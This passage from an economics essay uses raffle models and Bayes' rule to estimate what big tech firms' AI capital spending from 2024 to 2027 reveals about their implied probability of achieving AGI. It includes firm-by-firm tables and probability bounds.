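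The estimate attributes the whole 7% to jumps in AI. If dividends would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the remaining 5% implies about a 3% chance of a jump each year. The estimate also depends on the size of the jump. Investors who expected a 13.5-fold jump would need to give it only a 0.6% chance each year to justify the same share prices. These probabilities would reflect the beliefs of investors, which may differ from those of the firms doing the spending.

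### Firm by firm

A race could make the 2.7-fold estimate wrong, because firms competing for the same customers may each build for a larger share than they can all have. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each firm separately, assuming that each expects to be the only survivor and ignoring strategic interaction between them.

| Firm | Capex in 2022 | Capex, 2024–2027 | Jump that would justify it |
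|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0-fold |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5-fold |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6-fold |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1-fold |

They conclude that the implied jump is large even for individual firms. Oracle's jump in the table is three times Amazon's, but this doesn't show that Oracle is three times as optimistic, because Oracle started from a very small base and builds largely for OpenAI, while Amazon's base includes warehouses. If half of Amazon's 2022 capex went on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and that part has stayed the same since, the jump that would justify the rest is 3.0-fold instead of 2.0-fold, even though Amazon's beliefs are the same.

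The check also doesn't remove the effect of a race, since each firm's capex still includes what it spends to keep up with the others. If the five firms spent half of the $2.45 trillion only to win customers from one another, the other half would imply a jump of about 1.6-fold for the five together.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method finds the jump that managers believe has occurred, and that managers may be caught up in a bubble, as investors in fibre-optic cable were in the late 1990s. They also accept that winner-take-all races can make total spending too high, citing Dasgupta and Stiglitz's work on patent races. However, the implied jump would be too small if firms held back investment to protect a monopoly or if managers disliked risk.

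### How far should surprising spending move an estimate?

The spending is still some evidence about *p*. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can measure how strong that evidence is.

In the raffle, spending is proportional to *p* × *V*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(spending) = log(*p*) + log(*V*) + a constant

Suppose an observer's best guess at the firms' *p* is 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in powers of ten. She thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that *p* lies within a factor of 3.2 of her guess, between 1.6% and 16%. She is less sure of *V*, with a standard deviation of 1, or a factor of ten either way. Then the firms spend ten times as much as she expected. She should divide the surprise between *p* and *V* according to how uncertain she was about each. If her errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic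 scale and are unrelated to each other, the share that goes to *p* is

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

Her estimate of *p* rises by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, to 8%, while her estimate of the prize rises 6.3-fold. She has learned little about *p*, since she now sees a two-in-three chance that it lies between about 3% and 22%.

If her standard deviation for *V* had been 0.25, she would have attributed 80% of the surprise to *p*. Her estimate of *p* would have risen 6.3-fold, to about 32%, with a range of 19% to 53%.

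| Standard deviation for *V* (powers of ten) | Effect of a tenfold surprise on the estimate of *p* |
|---|---|
| 0 | Rises 10-fold |
| 0.25 | Rises 6.3-fold |
| 0.5 | Rises 3.2-fold |
| 1 | Rises 1.6-fold |
| 2 | Rises 1.1-fold |

This table does not include the size of the prize. If everyone knew that *V* was exactly $100 trillion, a small *p* would justify heavy spending, but observers could also infer that small *p* accurately from the spending. Uncertainty about the size of the prize, rather than the size itself, makes this inference less precise. People who argue that heavy spending proves little because the prize is vast should argue instead that nobody knows how vast it is, which is easy to defend for AGI.

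The observer may also be unsure how much of the budget ordinary customers will repay, how closely the contest resembles a raffle, and how risk-averse the firms are. If these unknowns add an independent uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 6.3-fold rise in the second row shrinks to 2.8-fold.

The observer's estimate of *p* also depends on whether *p* and *V* are correlated. She may think that firms that expect AGI tend to have in mind a modest version that is easier to build but earns less, so that a high *p* usually comes with a low *V*. With a correlation of −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5 for *p* and 1 for *V*, a tenfold surprise should leave her estimate of *p* unchanged, and she should attribute all of it to the prize. If enthusiasts instead tend to think AGI both more likely and more valuable, with a correlation of +0.5, the same surprise would raise her estimate of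 *p* 1.9-fold.

Real surprises have been smaller than tenfold. Someone who expected in 2022 that the five firms' capex would stay at $155 billion would have underestimated 2026 spending by a factor of 4.9. If all of the increase were a bet on AGI, a 5% estimate of the odds of success should rise to about 7% if the standard deviation for the prize is 1, or to 18% if it is 0.25. Revisions within a single year should have even less effect. Four of the firms raised their combined plans for 2026 from about $640 billion at the start of the year to about $730 billion by October. That increase would move a 5% estimate to 5.1% with a standard deviation of 1, or to 5.6% with a standard deviation of 0.25.

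### A lower bound on *p*

The observer can get something firmer if she is willing to put a ceiling on the prize. A firm that doesn't expect to lose money spends no more than *p* × *q* × *V*. The five firms' chances of winning can't add up to more than one, so if they agree about *p* and *V* and judge their own chances correctly, their total spending can't exceed *p* × *V*. It follows that

*p* ≥ total spending on the prize / largest possible *V*

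Adding the firms together removes *q*, which an outsider would otherwise have to guess.

If the winner could earn at most $10 trillion a year, the prize would be worth at most $100 trillion. If the whole $2.45 trillion were a bet on AGI, *p* would then have to be at least 2.5%. The table gives the minimum *p* for other earnings ceilings, and for cases in which ordinary profits repay part of the spending.

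| Part of the $2.45 trillion that depends on the prize | *V* at most $20 trillion | *V* at most $100 trillion | *V* at most $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Half | 6.1% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| A quarter | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The middle column seems the most reasonable, since $20 trillion may be too low a ceiling for someone who takes AGI seriously, and $1,000 trillion requires an economy much larger than today's. On those figures, the spending shows that the firms don't consider AGI practically impossible, but they could still think it has only a 1% chance.

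Overconfidence would weaken the bound, as would any motive other than profit, such as an executive's wish to be remembered for building AGI. If each of the five firms thought it had a 40% chance of winning, their chances would add up to 200%, and the bound would fall from 2.5% to 1.2%. Fear of losing existing profits matters less at this scale. Adding $2 trillion of search profits to a prize of $100 trillion lowers the bound only from 2.45% to 2.40%, if AGI is the only threat to those profits.

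The total also includes plans that the firms could still cut. They may intend to spend $1.09 trillion in 2027 only if the news about AI stays good. Their capex in 2024 and 2025 alone was $607 billion, which gives a bound of 0.6% with a ceiling of $100 trillion. Risk aversion raises the bound, because a cautious firm needs a higher *p* to make the same bet. A firm that follows the Kelly rule never stakes a larger share of its wealth than its chance of winning.

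An upper bound on *p* is harder to defend. If the prize were worth at least $5 trillion, the raffle would imply a *p* of no more than 61%, because more confident firms would have spent more. But that assumes they could have raised the money, bought the chips and connected the power. A firm that can't get another gigawatt of electricity spends no more if it is certain of AGI than if it is doubtful.

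### Are changes in spending better evidence?

An observer who doesn't know the size of the prize might still learn something about *p* by watching one firm's spending over time. In the simplest version of the raffle, if Alphabet doubled its bet on AGI while *V* and everything else stayed the same, its *p* would have doubled too, because *V* cancels when the two bets are compared. The required return cancels in a similar way when Wachter and Wachter compare capital before and after the jump, so they don't need to know it.

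The advantage depends on the prize changing less than the probability does. Suppose the observer expects a firm's *p* to move by about 0.2 powers of ten in a year, a factor of 1.6. A doubled budget should then raise her estimate of *p* by 74% if *V* typically moves by 0.1 powers of ten, but by only 15% if *V* typically moves by 0.4.

The same news often changes both the estimated odds of success and the expected payoff. A model that speeds up AI research makes AGI seem closer, and it may also suggest that the first firm to build AGI could keep its lead. Better sales raise ordinary profits, and the budget rises with them. Sometimes the budget rises only because equipment costs more. In April 2026, Meta raised the midpoint of its capital spending forecast from $125 billion to $135 billion, and gave "higher component pricing this year" as the main reason. That 8% increase is therefore almost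 no evidence of Meta's view of AGI.

Rivals make it harder still to infer probability from spending. If the prize is $1 trillion and rivals spend $640 billion in total, a firm's best budget is $160 billion. Each of the following changes would lead it to spend more.

| What changes | The firm's new budget | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm's *p* rises from 5% to 5.5% | $176 billion | 10% |
| Only this firm's *p* rises from 5% to 5.5%, and rivals don't react | $199 billion | 24% |
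| Each of its dollars buys 10% more tickets, and rivals don't react | $181 billion | 13% |
| Its rivals cut their total to $490 billion | $210 billion | 31% |

The largest budget increase occurs with no change in *p*. In the first two rows, the firm's belief changes in the same way, but its budget rises more than twice as much when its rivals don't share the new view. To infer a change in *p* from spending, an observer would need to know whether the news reached every firm and how this firm expected its rivals to respond.

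Comparing one firm's spending increase with its rivals' removes changes in the prize that affect every firm, but it also removes any shared rise in *p*. If a breakthrough convinced all five firms that AGI was twice as likely, and all five doubled their budgets, the comparison would show no difference between them.

A change in spending is therefore better evidence than the level of spending only when the observer knows what caused the change. The most useful case would be news that affected the timing or likelihood of AGI but not its value, the cost of equipment or the outlook for ordinary sales. A failed training run at one laboratory is closer to this case than a quarterly forecast, although it might also change that laboratory's *q*.

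An observer could also look at what a firm buys. De Finetti and Savage compared bets with the same stakes, so that a person's choice would show which event they thought more likely. Suppose a firm can spend $10 billion either on chips that will wear out by the end of 2030 or on a power plant that opens in 2031 and runs for ten years. Each would raise the firm's chance of winning by the same amount if AGI arrived while it was in use. If the prize were also worth the same today in either period, choosing the chips would show that the firm thinks AGI is at least as likely by 2030 as in the following decade. The observer could infer this without knowing *V*, but she wouldn't learn how likely the firm thinks AGI is in either period, because a firm that gives each period a 1% chance faces the same choice as one that gives each 40%.
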